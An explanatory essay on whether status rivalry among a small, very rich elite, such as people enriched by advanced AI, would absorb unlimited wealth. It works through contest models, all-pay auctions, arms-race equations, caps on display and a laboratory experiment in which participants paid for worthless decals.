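# Status rivalry among a small ruling elite as a source of unending demand

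## The question and the terms it needs

Status rivalry is competition to rank above certain others in wealth, honour, power or the splendour of one's possessions. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied it in ordinary households, which buy bigger houses and better cars partly because their neighbours do. It can also arise in a small elite, meaning a group of two to a few dozen actors who each hold great resources and compare themselves mainly with one another. Rival princes and rival states have both formed such groups. How a small elite spends its wealth matters a good deal to everyone outside it, especially if that wealth grows very large. Status rivalry is a reason to doubt the common hope that the very rich will run out of selfish uses for their money and use the rest to help others, because no amount of wealth can put every rival first.

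### The hope and the objection to it

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain the reasoning behind the hope in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go well or badly. They expect advanced AI to make the people who steer society millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Most people have some selfish desires and some concern for others. Spending on selfish desires usually has quickly diminishing returns: a second house adds less than the first, and a tenth adds hardly anything. The returns from helping others diminish more slowly, since there is nearly always someone else to help. So a rich enough actor reaches a point after which they give every further dollar to others, because they value that more than spending it on themselves.

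Forethought gives the formula U(x, y) = f(x) + y in a footnote, where x is what the actor wants for herself, y is what she wants for others, and f is a curve that flattens as x grows. The second term is a straight line, so her concern for others is a linear desire, meaning that each further unit of resources matters as much as the one before. Suppose she gains more from spending her first $1 billion on herself, and more from giving away every dollar after that. She then gives away half of a $2 billion fortune and 99.9 per cent of a $1 trillion one. Even if her concern for others were a tenth as strong, she would keep only $10 billion of the trillion and give away 99 per cent, assuming f is logarithmic. Her selfish desires are by then satiated, in the sense that she would spend no more on them if she became richer.

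Forethought accepts only part of this. If people deliberately decide how to use vast resources, most will go to the desires with the slowest diminishing returns, but those desires may have nothing to do with helping anyone. A person can want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Somebody might also want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude, partly from how modestly today's billionaires give, that abundance will probably raise the share of resources that goes to others, but that this is no strong reason to expect most resources to go to them.

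The art installations differ from the other examples because they depend on a rival. A lone ruler of the universe could want bliss, galaxies or shrines without limit, but wanting more than a rival requires having one, and how much is enough then depends on what the rival does. Such an installation is a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The money that goes into it is display spending, meaning resources that an actor keeps, destroys or gives away to get ahead of others. In the formula, the point where f flattens moves outward each time the rival spends more.

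The objection is much older than the essay. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their fellows. He thought people might satisfy the absolute needs within a century. He conceded that the relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", but then set them aside. He forecast that pursuing wealth for others would stay reasonable after pursuing it for oneself had stopped being so, an early form of the modern hope. Even the absolute needs may be harder to satisfy than he supposed. A 2019 commentary, also titled *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, gives the example of health care, on which people spend more and more for reasons that have little to do with outdoing anyone.

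The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth mainly to outdo those they consider their peers. Each gain soon becomes normal and stops pleasing them. Once they reach the usual standard of their class, they try to put a "wider and ever-widening pecuniary interval" between themselves and that standard, so he thought no general increase in wealth could satisfy a community of such people. The wealthy also have to display their wealth, through idleness, costly goods and retinues of servants, because others esteem them only for wealth they can see. Veblen based his argument on general observation, without measurements.

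The term positional good comes from the economist Fred Hirsch. His *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) distinguished the material economy, where productivity can keep raising output, from the positional economy of things that are scarce by nature or social convention, or that crowding spoils. His examples included old master paintings and leadership jobs. Once growth has met basic needs, people turn to these goods, but supply cannot keep up with demand. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, quotes Hirsch's image of the resulting waste: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, and that the comparative sense of the term, which concerns rank, comes from a later economist, Robert Frank. Two collectors can bid against each other for the last Rembrandt on the market, a positional good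 in Hirsch's sense, without either caring about rank. First place in a ranking is positional in both senses, because it is defined by comparison and there is only one.

### Three things "unending" can mean

Even if the desire for superiority has no natural end, it is still unclear what share of a growing fortune people will spend on it. Hirsch expected families to spend a rising share of their income on positional goods as they grew richer. Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, tested the logic of that claim with a simple model and found that it holds only under some assumptions. In the model, identical people divide their resources between ordinary consumption, c₁, and goods that bring only status, c₂. A person's status is their own c₂ divided by the average. Because they all spend the same amount on status, everyone's status is 1, however much they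 spend.

As these people get richer, further consumption adds less and less to their satisfaction, which pushes them towards status. But status also becomes more expensive, because everyone else is spending more on it too. Which effect is stronger depends on γ, a number always below 1 that measures how well consumption and status substitute for each other. If people give the two equal weight, display spending is c₂ = c₁^(1−γ), where c₁ is consumption.

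If γ = ½, they are good substitutes, and display spending is the square root of consumption. People with 110 units of wealth spend 10 on display, or 9 per cent, while people with 10,100 units spend 100, or 1 per cent. Their demand for display keeps growing as they get richer, but it takes a shrinking share of their wealth. This does not undermine the hope, which is about what the very rich do with most of their money.

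When γ = 0, half of an actor's wealth goes to the contest at every level of wealth, which is 55 units out of 110 and 5,050 out of 10,100. This is constant-share demand, which takes the same fraction of wealth at any size. If demand takes this form, the rich will not end up giving away almost everything. But an actor who becomes a million times richer also has a million times more left for all other purposes. The effect on people outside the contest depends on the share, and would be very small at 10 per cent but large at 95 per cent.

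Let γ = −1, so that consumption and status are poor substitutes. Display spending is then the square of consumption. It takes 100 of 110 units of wealth, or 91 per cent, and 10,000 of 10,100, or 99 per cent. Demand of this kind is all-absorbing, meaning that nearly all of each further unit of wealth goes into display. Growth leaves almost nothing for anybody else, so this version would defeat the hope entirely.

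Brekke and colleagues concluded that theory gives no general reason to expect more status-seeking in rich societies than in poor ones. Their model also leaves out concern for others. If that concern is added in the linear form used in Forethought's formula, display spending stops at a fixed sum in all three cases, because another unit of display gives less advantage the more the rivals already have on show. So an insatiable wish to be superior is not enough to defeat the hope. Either concern for others must also fade, about as fast as the appetite for display, or each further unit of display must keep its value as spending grows. Models of contests differ on whether it does.

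### Rank, lead and the reasons for wanting them

Rank is an actor's place in the order (first, second, third), whatever the size of the gaps. A lead is the amount by which an actor exceeds a rival. Suppose an actor who cares only about rank has 1,000 units and her only rival has 100. She can secure first place by displaying 101, and a 102nd unit would gain her nothing. If both actors have 1,000, there is no such stopping point, because each can top whatever the other displays until one runs out or gives up. An actor who wants a lead may have no stopping point even against a much poorer rival, because the gap can always widen. Forethought's collector of art installations wants rank, while Veblen's rich man, who strives for an ever-wider gap, wants a lead. Evidence that people care about rank is weak evidence that they care about a lead, and vice versa.

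People care both about the benefits rank brings and about rank for its own sake, as Landes (2013) notes in *Positional Concerns and Institutions*, a review of the moral arguments for regulating status competition. Veblen stressed emulation but allowed that people also accumulate wealth for comfort, security and power. Brekke and colleagues quote the anthropologist Franz Boas, who reported in 1897 that a Kwakiutl chief on the Pacific coast of North America lost influence with his tribe if he could not match a rival's destruction of property. A chief who burned his blankets may therefore have been protecting his pride, his position or both.

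The spending can look the same in either case, but different things would end it. If actors want to be first because second place is dangerous, a credible guarantee of safety removes the demand, and great wealth may help to pay for one. If they want influence, a settled division of powers might end it. If they want to be first for its own sake, guarantees won't end the demand, but a cap can still help, meaning a law, custom or agreement that limits display spending. Rivals who all cut their display in proportion keep their ranks and save the difference, though a rival who hoped to overtake the others will not see this as a gain.

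### Why a small elite may differ from a whole society

The model of Brekke and colleagues assumes that each person takes average spending as given. This is reasonable for one household among millions, but not for one actor among three, whose display spending raises what the other two must match. An actor's response slope is the amount by which its display spending rises when rivals' display spending rises by one unit. Rivals in a small elite know one another, so each can respond to a specific person's move, but can also foresee such a response and hold back. Any of them can reach first place, whereas a household in a large country can hope to rise only slightly in the ranking, and much of its display spending has other uses.

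Small numbers also make agreement easier. Landes describes positional rivalry as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no one gains by holding back alone. Millions of households need a government to solve it, while three actors can negotiate a cap and watch whether the others keep it. But one refusal is enough to wreck their agreement, and the most powerful actors often have no authority above them to enforce it. It is hard to say in advance whether closeness makes such a group more or less wasteful than a whole society.

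### What each kind of evidence could show

Nobody has yet observed a handful of actors dividing near-limitless wealth, so all the evidence is indirect. Contest models can show how much display follows from a given desire for rank and a given number of rivals, but not whether anyone has that desire. Experiments can test for the desire by offering rank that brings neither money nor safety and seeing whether people still pay for it, but the sums are small and the participants are rarely rich. Surveys of the wealthy, and records of what they buy and give away, at least cover people more like the elite in question. But they cover only present levels of wealth, and a record of a purchase seldom reveals the motive.

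Ethnographers have described leaders who knew each other by name and competed by giving away or destroying goods. These accounts can show how far such contests went and what stopped them, though the leaders commanded far less than a modern billionaire does. Histories of courts and ruling families cover generations, long enough to see whether display kept pace with wealth and whether caps held. Rivalry between states involves the largest sums, but a government that builds a bigger battleship may want security as much as prestige. There are so far only arguments about the few people who might one day control advanced AI, and the premises about human rivalry in those arguments have to come from the other cases.

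## What contest models predict when there are only a few rivals

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. Economists have used the idea to study lobbying, research races and wars, and it also fits a small elite competing for first place. The main question for these models is whether display spending keeps pace as the rivals grow richer.

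### One contest in three versions

Suppose two rivals each hold wealth W, and each spends an amount x on display and the rest on private consumption. Spending more on display improves a rival's chance of coming first but doesn't guarantee it, because onlookers may disagree about whose palace is grander. Suppose also that each rival's chance equals its share of the total spent on display. A rival who spends 30 when the other spends 10 then has a 75 per cent chance of coming first.

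In Version A, the rivals want only consumption and rank. Each tries to maximize ln(W − x) + a × (chance of first place). The logarithm, ln, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and a is the value of coming first rather than second. If a = 1, first place is worth as much as multiplying one's consumption by about 2.7.

A rival adds to its display until the next unit costs as much satisfaction as it brings. The cost is the lost consumption, 1/(W − x). As for the gain, if the opponent displays y, another unit raises the chance of first place by y/(x + y)². The rivals are identical, so they end up displaying the same amount, and this expression becomes 1/(4x). Setting a/(4x) equal to 1/(W − x) gives

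x = aW/(4 + a).

At a = 1, each rival spends 20 per cent of its wealth on display, whether W is a thousand or a trillion, so this is constant-share demand. Each has an even chance of first place, the same as if neither had displayed anything. The share rises slowly with a, the passion for rank. It reaches 50 per cent at a = 4 and 95 per cent only at a = 76, when first place is worth as much as multiplying one's consumption by a 34-digit number.

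With N rivals each spending x on display, another unit of display raises a rival's chance of first place by (N − 1)/(N²x), and each rival spends x = a(N − 1)W/(N² + a(N − 1)). At a = 1, the share of W spent on display falls from 20 per cent with two rivals to 14 per cent with five and about 8 per cent with ten, because extra display adds less to the chance of first place when there are more rivals. But this fall depends on nobody caring about second or third place. If each rival cares about the fraction of the others it outranks, and the order within each pair depends only on those two rivals' displays, the share stays at 20 per cent for any N. If beating each additional rival is instead worth a further a = 1, the share rises to 69 per cent with ten rivals.

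In Version B, each rival also supports a cause, and every unit it gives adds a constant b to its satisfaction. This is the linear desire on which the modern hope relies. No rival will now spend a unit on anything that brings less than b. Each therefore stops consuming at 1/b and stops spending on display where a/(4x) = b, which means x = a/(4b). Neither limit depends on wealth. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, each rival consumes 100 units, displays 25 and gives the cause everything above 125, which is 87.5 per cent of a fortune of 1,000 and 99.99 per cent of a fortune of a million. The rivals still want to be first as much as before, but first place is worth only a, and a rich rival places a higher value on the good its money can do.

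In Version C, the rivals care about the size of their lead instead of their rank. Each unit by which one rival's display exceeds the other's adds a constant d to its satisfaction, so the next unit of display is always worth d. If d is smaller than b, neither rival displays anything. If d is larger than b, demand for display is all-absorbing: consumption stops at 1/d, the cause gets nothing and everything else goes on display. Because the rivals are equally rich, neither gains a lead from this spending. A cap that banned display would also leave them level, and they would keep the money.

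| Wealth of each rival | Version A: display when rank is the only other desire | Version B: display when there is also a cause | Version C: display when the lead matters more than the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 25 (2.5%) | 950 (95%) |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 (20%) | 25 (0.0025%) | 999,950 (99.995%) |

The table uses a = 1, b = 0.01 and d = 0.02. Every version has two rivals who can never both be first, but the share of a large fortune that they spend on display ranges from almost none to almost all. The scarcity of first place therefore does little to determine how much they spend. That depends on what else the rivals want, and on whether they value rank or a lead.

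Version C makes the strong assumption that a lead of one million matters as much over a rival who displays a billion as over one who displays a thousand. If actors care instead about the ratio of their display to their rival's, the satisfaction from a lead becomes d × ln(x/y), another unit of display is worth d/x, and display stops at the fixed sum d/b. An actor will spend almost everything on display only if he cares about the absolute gap and values each further unit of it as much as the last.

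Version B is fragile too, because it depends on concern for the cause never fading. If each doubling of a rival's giving adds as much satisfaction as a doubling of its consumption, then at a = 1 display takes 11 per cent of wealth at every level, and consumption and the cause take 44 per cent each. The cause would get much less than the 99 per cent some might hope for, but still a great deal of money.

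### Richer rivals and more decisive contests

In *The Power of Money*, Schroyen and Treich (2016) analysed a general form of Version A, which they call a privilege contest because the winner gains prestige but no money. They proved that if both rivals grow richer, both spend more on the contest, because a richer person misses the money less. Whether they spend a larger share of their wealth depends on how quickly private consumption loses its appeal. If another unit of consumption c is worth 1/c^σ, a higher σ means a faster loss, and spending on display is proportional to c^σ. As both grow richer, the share of wealth spent on display stays constant if σ = 1 (the logarithmic case), shrinks if σ is smaller and grows if σ is larger. Brekke and colleagues' model produces the same three patterns, although nobody in it competes for a single first place.

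In Schroyen and Treich's example with σ = 2, display takes 64 per cent of wealth when each rival has 10 units, 73 per cent when each has 20 and 96 per cent when each has 1,000. So an ordinary wish for rank, without an unlimited appetite for a lead, can absorb nearly all the wealth of people who have tired of consumption and care about nothing else. If they also value each extra unit spent on a cause equally, display again stops at a fixed sum, whatever σ is.

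Not every contest grows with wealth. Schroyen and Treich also studied one in which rivals put in personal effort to win money. Greater wealth reduces effort in that contest, because the prize means less to a rich person. The concern in a very rich elite is therefore contests in which rivals spend money to win honour.

The prediction changes if the loser forfeits everything. Schroyen and Treich mention an older model of this kind by Skaperdas and Gan, in which wealth makes people fight harder because they have more to lose. Suppose two rivals care only about a cause, each unit they give to it is worth the same as the last, and whoever comes second loses the power to give anything. Each then maximises its chance of winning times its remaining wealth, W − x, and spends W/3 on the contest. A third of their combined wealth goes into rivalry even though neither is vain. In Version B, linear concern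 for others limits spending on rank because coming second hurts only one's pride.

Spending also depends on how reliably the bigger display wins. In Version A, doubling one's display relative to the rival's doubles the odds of first place. Schroyen and Treich use a more general rule under which doubling it multiplies the odds by 2^m. At a = 1, two rivals spend 15 per cent of their wealth on display if m = 0.7 and 33 per cent if m = 2. Schroyen and Treich cite estimates of m from battles of about 0.7 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War. Rivalry in display has no equivalent of a battle to settle who won, so a low m seems the safer guess.

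The limiting case is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone forfeits their bid. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out every equilibrium of this game. Rivals can't settle on fixed bids, because each would want to outbid the other slightly or drop out, so they bid at random. If two rivals both value the prize at 100, each is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. Their bids average 50 each, or 100 in total, so neither can expect a net gain. With three or more such rivals there are infinitely many equilibria, but total spending still averages 100.

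The result that rivals spend the whole value of the prize supports the idea of unending demand only if that value keeps rising with wealth. A more decisive contest raises spending, but if the value of the prize is fixed, spending still doesn't grow with wealth. In Version B, first place is worth a/b, or 100 units, to any rival above a modest level of wealth. An all-pay auction would therefore raise average display from 25 units each to 50, which is still a negligible part of a million. In Version A, the prize is worth more money to a richer rival, and the auction raises the average share spent on display from 20 to 37 per cent.

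Rivals spend much less in the auction when they value first place unequally. If one values it at 100 and the other at 50, the weaker rival bids nothing half the time, and total spending averages 37.5, compared with 100 if both valued it at 100. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard 2010) showed that this reduction depends on the rivals knowing how much each values the prize. Members of a small elite probably know one another better than strangers do, though a rival may well exaggerate their determination.

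The best-known claim that richer people devote a larger share of their income to display comes from a model of a whole society. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2002), Hopkins and Kornienko assumed that people care about their rank in the consumption of one positional good. Richer people buy more of it, so everyone has the same rank in consumption as in income, but each person has to spend enough to stop those just below from overtaking them. In a more affluent society those rivals can afford more, and Hopkins and Kornienko concluded that people there spend a higher proportion of their income on the good. In the version they published in 2004, they made the weaker claim that almost everyone spends more.

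Both versions also conclude that people are worse off at each level of income in the richer society. But someone whose income stays the same while others' incomes rise has fallen in the ranking, so this doesn't mean that growth harms everyone. Hopkins and Kornienko's later paper, *Status, affluence, and inequality* (2009), found that competition eases when incomes are further apart. If all incomes rise and the gaps between them do not shrink, everyone can gain. This suggests that a small elite is most at risk of intense competition when its members' incomes are nearly equal.

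### When each rival responds to the other

So far the rivals have chosen their display once, each correctly anticipating the other. An arms race suggests something different, a series of moves in which each side's spending provokes the other's. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described such races in the 1930s with two equations. If x and y are the two sides' armaments, then

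dx/dt = ky − fx + g and dy/dt = k′x − f′y + g′.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each side's armaments grow. The first term on the right is the reaction to the rival, the second is the burden of paying for one's own arms, and the third is a standing grievance or ambition that would make a side arm even against an unarmed opponent. Each side stops adding arms when its terms sum to zero. For the first side, this happens at x = (k/f)y + g/f, so its response slope is k/f. The race settles down if the product of the two response slopes is below one. Otherwise, it has no stable end point unless one side runs out of money.

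Suppose each of two rivals wants to display 10 units plus 0.9 of whatever the other displays. They start at 10 each, rise to 19, then 27.1, and approach 100, ten times what either would have displayed alone. If the slope of each rival's response were 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would level off at 20, and at 0.99 they would level off at 1,000. At a slope of exactly 1, each adds another 10 units every round without end. One rival's slope can be above 1 without causing an endless race, provided the other's is low enough to keep the product of the two below 1. With slopes of 1.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the rivals settle at 250 and 160.

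Richardson's equations contain no budget and no account of what either side wants. The standing term matters as much as the slopes. If it stays fixed at 10 units as the rivals grow richer, display at a slope of 0.9 stays at 100 units and becomes a trivial share of their wealth. If the standing term grows in proportion to wealth, so does display. A high slope makes rivalry wasteful, but a slope below one does not determine whether demand is satiated or unending.

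The three-version example shows that rivals can spend heavily on display even when neither would respond to a small increase by the other. In Version A, each rival's response slope at the equilibrium is zero, yet 20 per cent of wealth goes on display. The slope is zero because two effects cancel out: a small increase by one rival makes first place harder for the other to win but no less worth competing for. In Version C, the slope is also zero, because another unit of display is worth d whatever the rival does, yet display takes almost all wealth.

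Schroyen and Treich found that in unequal contests, the rival in front spends more when the other does, while the rival behind tends to cut back. In one of their examples, the richer rival has 17 units of wealth and the poorer has 10. If the poorer rival's wealth rises to 14, both spend more. If the richer rival's wealth then rises to 20, the richer one spends still more and the poorer one spends less. The contest can therefore intensify when the poorer rival catches up and ease when the richer one pulls ahead.

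How people respond to others' spending also depends on whether they care about their rank or the size of their lead. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) models a large population whose members care about the distance between their own consumption and other people's. If they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, each person displays more when others do, whether those others are richer or poorer. Extra spending at the top can then affect people lower down, which it cannot do in the 2004 rank model because people there only have to stay ahead of those beneath them. Greater inequality, which tends to reduce display when people care about rank, can therefore increase it when they care about the size of their lead.

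Wealth may raise response slopes. In *Status substitution and conspicuous consumption*, Ghiglino and Langtry (2026) model people who feel uncomfortable when their display differs from their neighbours', and the rich can afford to respond more. A simplified version of the model has two equally rich rivals who compare themselves only with each other, and leaves out the status of the groups they belong to. The response slope is then βw/(1 + βw), where w is wealth and β is the strength of the discomfort. At β = 1, the slope is 0.5 when w = 1, 0.9 when w = 9 and 0.99 when w = 99. As wealth grows, the slope approaches one, Richardson's threshold, but never reaches it, and display settles at a constant share of wealth.

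### Caps and cheap tokens

In Versions A and C, a cap that banned display would leave two equally rich rivals no worse placed and with more to spend. With the values in the table, rivals who prize a lead would each have 950 units of a 1,000-unit fortune to reallocate, and would consume 50 more and give the other 900 to their cause.

The cap needs enforcing. In Version C, if one rival keeps to the agreement, the other gains 0.01 more satisfaction for each unit it moves from its cause back to display. Display is easier to police than missiles, which an army can hide, because display only works if people see it. But a rival could still build in secret and unveil the result when it is too late for the other side to respond.

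Unequal wealth makes agreement harder. Suppose two rivals with different causes have 3 million and 1 million units, and again value a unit of lead at 0.02 and a unit of giving at 0.01. Without a cap on display, the richer rival has a lead of 2 million, worth 40,000. A ban on display would let it give away almost 3 million, but that is worth only 30,000, so it refuses. Both could accept an agreement in which the richer rival displays 2 million and the poorer one displays nothing. This keeps the lead intact and frees about a million on each side, though the poorer rival has to sign an agreement that confirms its lower status.

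Whether everyone gains from limits on display also depends on people's motives. In Hopkins's model, when everyone both resents being behind and enjoys being ahead, the ideal limits leave everyone better off. When people resent those above them but feel compassion for those below, the limits that are best for society as a whole leave the rich worse off, because they give up display to reduce envy that they don't suffer themselves. Members of a small elite who resent being behind one another and enjoy being ahead therefore have more reason to accept a cap.

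A badly chosen cap on bids can increase spending. In the all-pay auction between rivals who value first place at 100 and 50, total spending averages 37.5. If each bid is limited to 24, both rivals bid exactly 24, for a total of 48. The stronger rival can no longer outbid the weaker one, who now has an even chance of winning and so always enters. A limit of 10 would cut the total to 20. The theory therefore favours strict caps over moderate ones. Later sections describe what happened when some courts and navies were subject to real caps.

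A more hopeful reply is that rank does not need expensive display. Two rivals could settle who is first by tossing a coin for a title, playing chess or competing for a medal worth nothing as metal. In Version A, a coin toss gives each rival the same even chance of first place as the contest, and saves each 20 per cent of their wealth.

After the toss, at a = 1, the loser can either accept second place and consume all its wealth, or start displaying again and force a new contest. A new contest would reduce its satisfaction from consumption by 0.22 but give it an even chance of first place, and that chance is worth 0.5. The loser therefore prefers a new contest, while the winner, who would lose 0.72, does not. The token settles rank only if the loser and the onlookers treat the result as final and no longer admire the grander palace.

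A token that costs nothing to make can still sell for a high price. In *Allocating Positional Goods*, Xiao (2026) studied a seller who offers many buyers different tiers of a good, such as credit cards or digital collectibles, where a higher tier costs virtually nothing extra to produce. Buyers will pay for a higher tier because it puts them above others. Under standard assumptions about how much buyers value status, the seller earns most by giving each paying buyer a separate tier, which an all-pay auction can achieve. Limiting the seller to a single tier helps buyers overall if few of them value status far more than the rest. The limit can hurt buyers overall if there is a long tail of people who value status enormously, because those people lose more from sharing a tier than the others save.

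The money Xiao's buyers pay goes to the seller and remains available for other uses. In an earlier model by Bagwell and Bernheim, wealthy people likewise pay more than the cost of production for luxury brands that are no better than budget brands. A well-designed luxury tax in that model falls entirely on profit and does not distort anyone's choices. How much outsiders lose from status rivalry therefore depends on where the money goes. Building a pyramid uses up labour and stone, whereas buying a title only moves money to whoever grants it. If a small elite bid against each other for titles sold by a fund for the poor, outsiders would lose nothing, though the elite would first have to agree that the fund's titles were the ones that conferred status.

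Tokens work better for rivals who want a higher rank than for rivals who want a large lead. A medal shows who came first but not by how much. A numerical score, such as a chess rating, can show the size of a lead, and rivals who care about the score itself may compete over it indefinitely while using few resources. But a score will not satisfy someone who wants more galaxies than a rival.

### More contests, or more useful ones

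Another way to reduce the harm from rivalry is to give people different things to be first at. In the abstract of *Polycentric status contests* (2026), Vlad Tarko accepts Hirsch's worry that positional competition becomes more prominent as societies grow richer, but predicts that markets will limit the damage. As positional goods become more expensive, suppliers create alternatives, which tend to break up the worst hierarchies into competing ones and replace the most damaging competitions with more beneficial ones. Tarko argues that governments often protect a monopolistic hierarchy instead.

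Increasing the number of contests may not reduce total spending. If two rivals value a single title at 100 each, they spend 100 on it between them in an all-pay auction. If two titles that both rivals value at 50 replace it, they spend 50 on each, so the total is still 100. They spend less only when their tastes differ. If one rival values the first title at 90 and the second at 10, and the other has the opposite tastes, they spend about 11 in total, and each usually gets the title it prefers.

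A large society can offer enough contests for nearly everyone to have some hope of winning one. A small elite has fewer members to spread across contests, but also fewer tastes to satisfy, and three rulers might be content as the greatest builder, the greatest scholar and the greatest patron of music. They would have to stop asking who was greatest overall, which may be hard for people so absorbed in one another. Tarko's mechanism also relies on suppliers being free to set up new hierarchies, which rulers may be able to prevent.

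A contest may also produce something useful for people outside it, which is the subject of *Efficient status seeking* (Congleton, 1989). Rob Henderson's summary of the paper contrasts mountaineers, whose race to the highest peaks does little for anyone else, with scientists, whose competition for prestige produces knowledge that everyone can use. Congleton suggested that societies tend to move from wasteful status games towards useful ones, partly because outsiders suppress games that harm them, such as duelling, and partly because players often prefer a game that offers more than status.

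Outsiders can suppress a harmful status contest only if they have some power over the players, and they may have none over a small, very powerful elite. The players' own preferences are a better reason for optimism, though they are not certain to work either. A rival who cares even slightly about a cause would rather gain rank by supporting it than by building monuments, if onlookers admire both equally.

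The three-version example shows how much it could matter if rivals competed by giving to the cause, so that each unit given counted as display and also added b. If each rival has a fortune of 1,000, the cause receives about 903 units from each in Version B instead of 875, and 967 in Version C instead of nothing. Version C, in which rivals have an insatiable wish for a lead, changes from the worst case for outsiders to the best. The benefit to outsiders then depends on whether the most admired gifts are also the most helpful.

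Cabo, Jean-Marie and Tidball (2024), in *Positional and conformist effects in voluntary public good provision*, studied this kind of rivalry in more detail, with two players who can contribute to something they both enjoy. If each wants to give more than the other, usually only the one who cares more about status contributes. Both give everything they have only if both care strongly about status.

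The result changes if one player wants to stand out and the other wants to fit in. The conformist gives to close the gap with the leader, who then gives more to reopen it, so together they may give more than the leader could afford alone. Cabo and colleagues warn that players with large endowments and strong status concerns may provide more of the public good than is worth having, since each extra unit is worth less than the one before. That seems a real possibility for an elite with vast wealth and a narrow favoured cause, such as a city's concert halls.

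Rivals can also seek status by becoming richer than one another, either by producing more or by grabbing what others have produced. Amegashie (2024) analysed this choice in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*. When property is secure and production pays well, a stronger desire for status leads to more production and less grabbing. When property is very insecure and there are many contestants, it leads to less production and more grabbing. Because the second result requires many contestants, it may not apply to a handful of rivals.

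Amegashie's two-contestant example is closer to a small elite. If one contestant comes to care more about status, both put more effort into grabbing, and the other produces less. One ambitious member can therefore draw a more contented rival into a struggle it would have preferred to avoid. Partial protection of property can also increase grabbing. In another two-person example, grabbing rises until a quarter of output is secure, because people produce more when they can keep some of it, which leaves more to fight over. Further security reduces grabbing only beyond that point, which a small elite with no authority above it may never reach.

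## What experiments on rank and display have found

The contest models assume that people want rank. To test this, and to measure how much people increase their own display when rivals increase theirs, experimenters have let them try to outdo one another in something useless.

### Paying for worthless decals

In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) let 224 participants at the University of Essex buy digital decals, which were pictures of the laboratory's logo. Participants played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round they had a minute to drag sliders on a screen to the halfway mark, earning a token for each one they placed correctly. They could then buy decals for one token each. A token was worth 50 pence if the computer picked that round for payment, while the decals had no monetary value and vanished when the round ended. Buyers received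 only a place in a table showing how many decals each group member had bought.

The table included the other players' usernames in half of the sessions. In the rest, people could see where they stood but not who had bought what. The usernames were computer-generated, such as "offendedBoa4", so even when they were shown, nobody's reputation outside the room was at risk. In the last five rounds of every session, each player could revise their own purchase after seeing the others', and the computer then put one of the four revisions into effect at random.

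In the first ten rounds, players bought decals on 691 of 2,240 occasions, or 31 per cent. Average spending started at about 3.5 tokens, out of typical earnings of 20 to 30. By the tenth round it had fallen below 3 in groups with usernames and below 2 in anonymous groups. Buyers in the groups with usernames kept spending 9 to 12 tokens each, while anonymous buyers cut back from 9 or 10 to 6 or 7. Having an audience seems to have helped sustain spending on decals, although the overall difference between the two kinds of group was only about one token, which could be due to chance.

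When the rules changed, average spending almost doubled. The share of players buying decals rose from 27 per cent in round 10 to 73 per cent in round 11, and was still 59 per cent in round 15. Spending per buyer did not rise, so the increase came from new buyers. It came before anyone had revised a purchase, and few players made much use of the option to revise. Players changed only 63 of the 410 purchases that Freer and colleagues analysed most closely.

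One explanation for the jump is that people are keener to enter a contest when they know they will be able to respond to their rivals. Another is that the new instructions renewed the interest of bored players. Freer and colleagues suspect that this restart effect accounts for part of the jump, but they had no comparison group that restarted under the old rules. They also did not test what happened when purchases stayed private, and their instructions told players that they would "compare collections". Some of the buying may have come from boredom or a wish to play along. Even so, a large minority of people paid small amounts of real money for a higher number in a table that only three strangers would see.

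### Rank or lead

A player who cared only about rank would buy one decal more than the person she wanted to beat. If the others had bought 14, 9 and 6, second place would cost 10 tokens. In the last five rounds, players could see the others' purchases before settling on a number, so this was easy to get right. Only about a third of buyers with a clear place in the order bought the minimum needed to hold it. When players revised their purchases in a way that changed the excess over that minimum, they increased it 28 times and reduced it 20 times.

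Some of this is inertia, since players who never revise their choices cannot be fine-tuning them. But anyone who wanted only rank could easily have saved money, and few players did. The result counts against models like Hopkins and Kornienko's, in which only a person's place in the order matters.

In the best-fitting of the seven models that Freer and colleagues compared, people compare themselves with each rival separately and mind falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. A lead of x decals over a rival is worth 1 − e^(−px), and a shortfall of x decals takes away 1 − e^(−qx), where q is larger than p. Each extra decal of lead or shortfall matters less than the one before, and no lead can be worth more than 1. With p = 0.6, the value they use as an illustration, a lead of one decal is worth 0.45, a lead of two is worth 0.70 and a lead of five is worth 0.95.

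This kind of appetite is for a lead, but it has a natural limit, unlike the appetite in Version C of the contest model. The evidence for the limit is indirect. Freer and colleagues based the shape of the formula on earlier psychology and did not estimate p or q. They observed that players spent less when the others' purchases were more spread out, as they would if distant rivals mattered less to them than close ones.

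The other models fit the purchases less well. If people simply wanted to match the group, purchases should have converged, but they stayed as scattered as before. If people wanted either to reach at least the group's average or to stay out of the contest, nobody should have bought some decals but fewer than the average, yet about half of all buyers did.

### Whether higher earners spent more

If display takes a constant share of income, a player who earns more should spend more on it. In the last five rounds, buyers spent about 8 tokens on average and the typical player earned about 18, so a constant share would mean spending roughly 4 more tokens on display for every 10 extra tokens earned. Freer and colleagues found no such increase. They estimate that spending was 0.2 tokens lower for every 10 extra tokens earned, with a 95 per cent range from about 1.6 lower to 1.2 higher.

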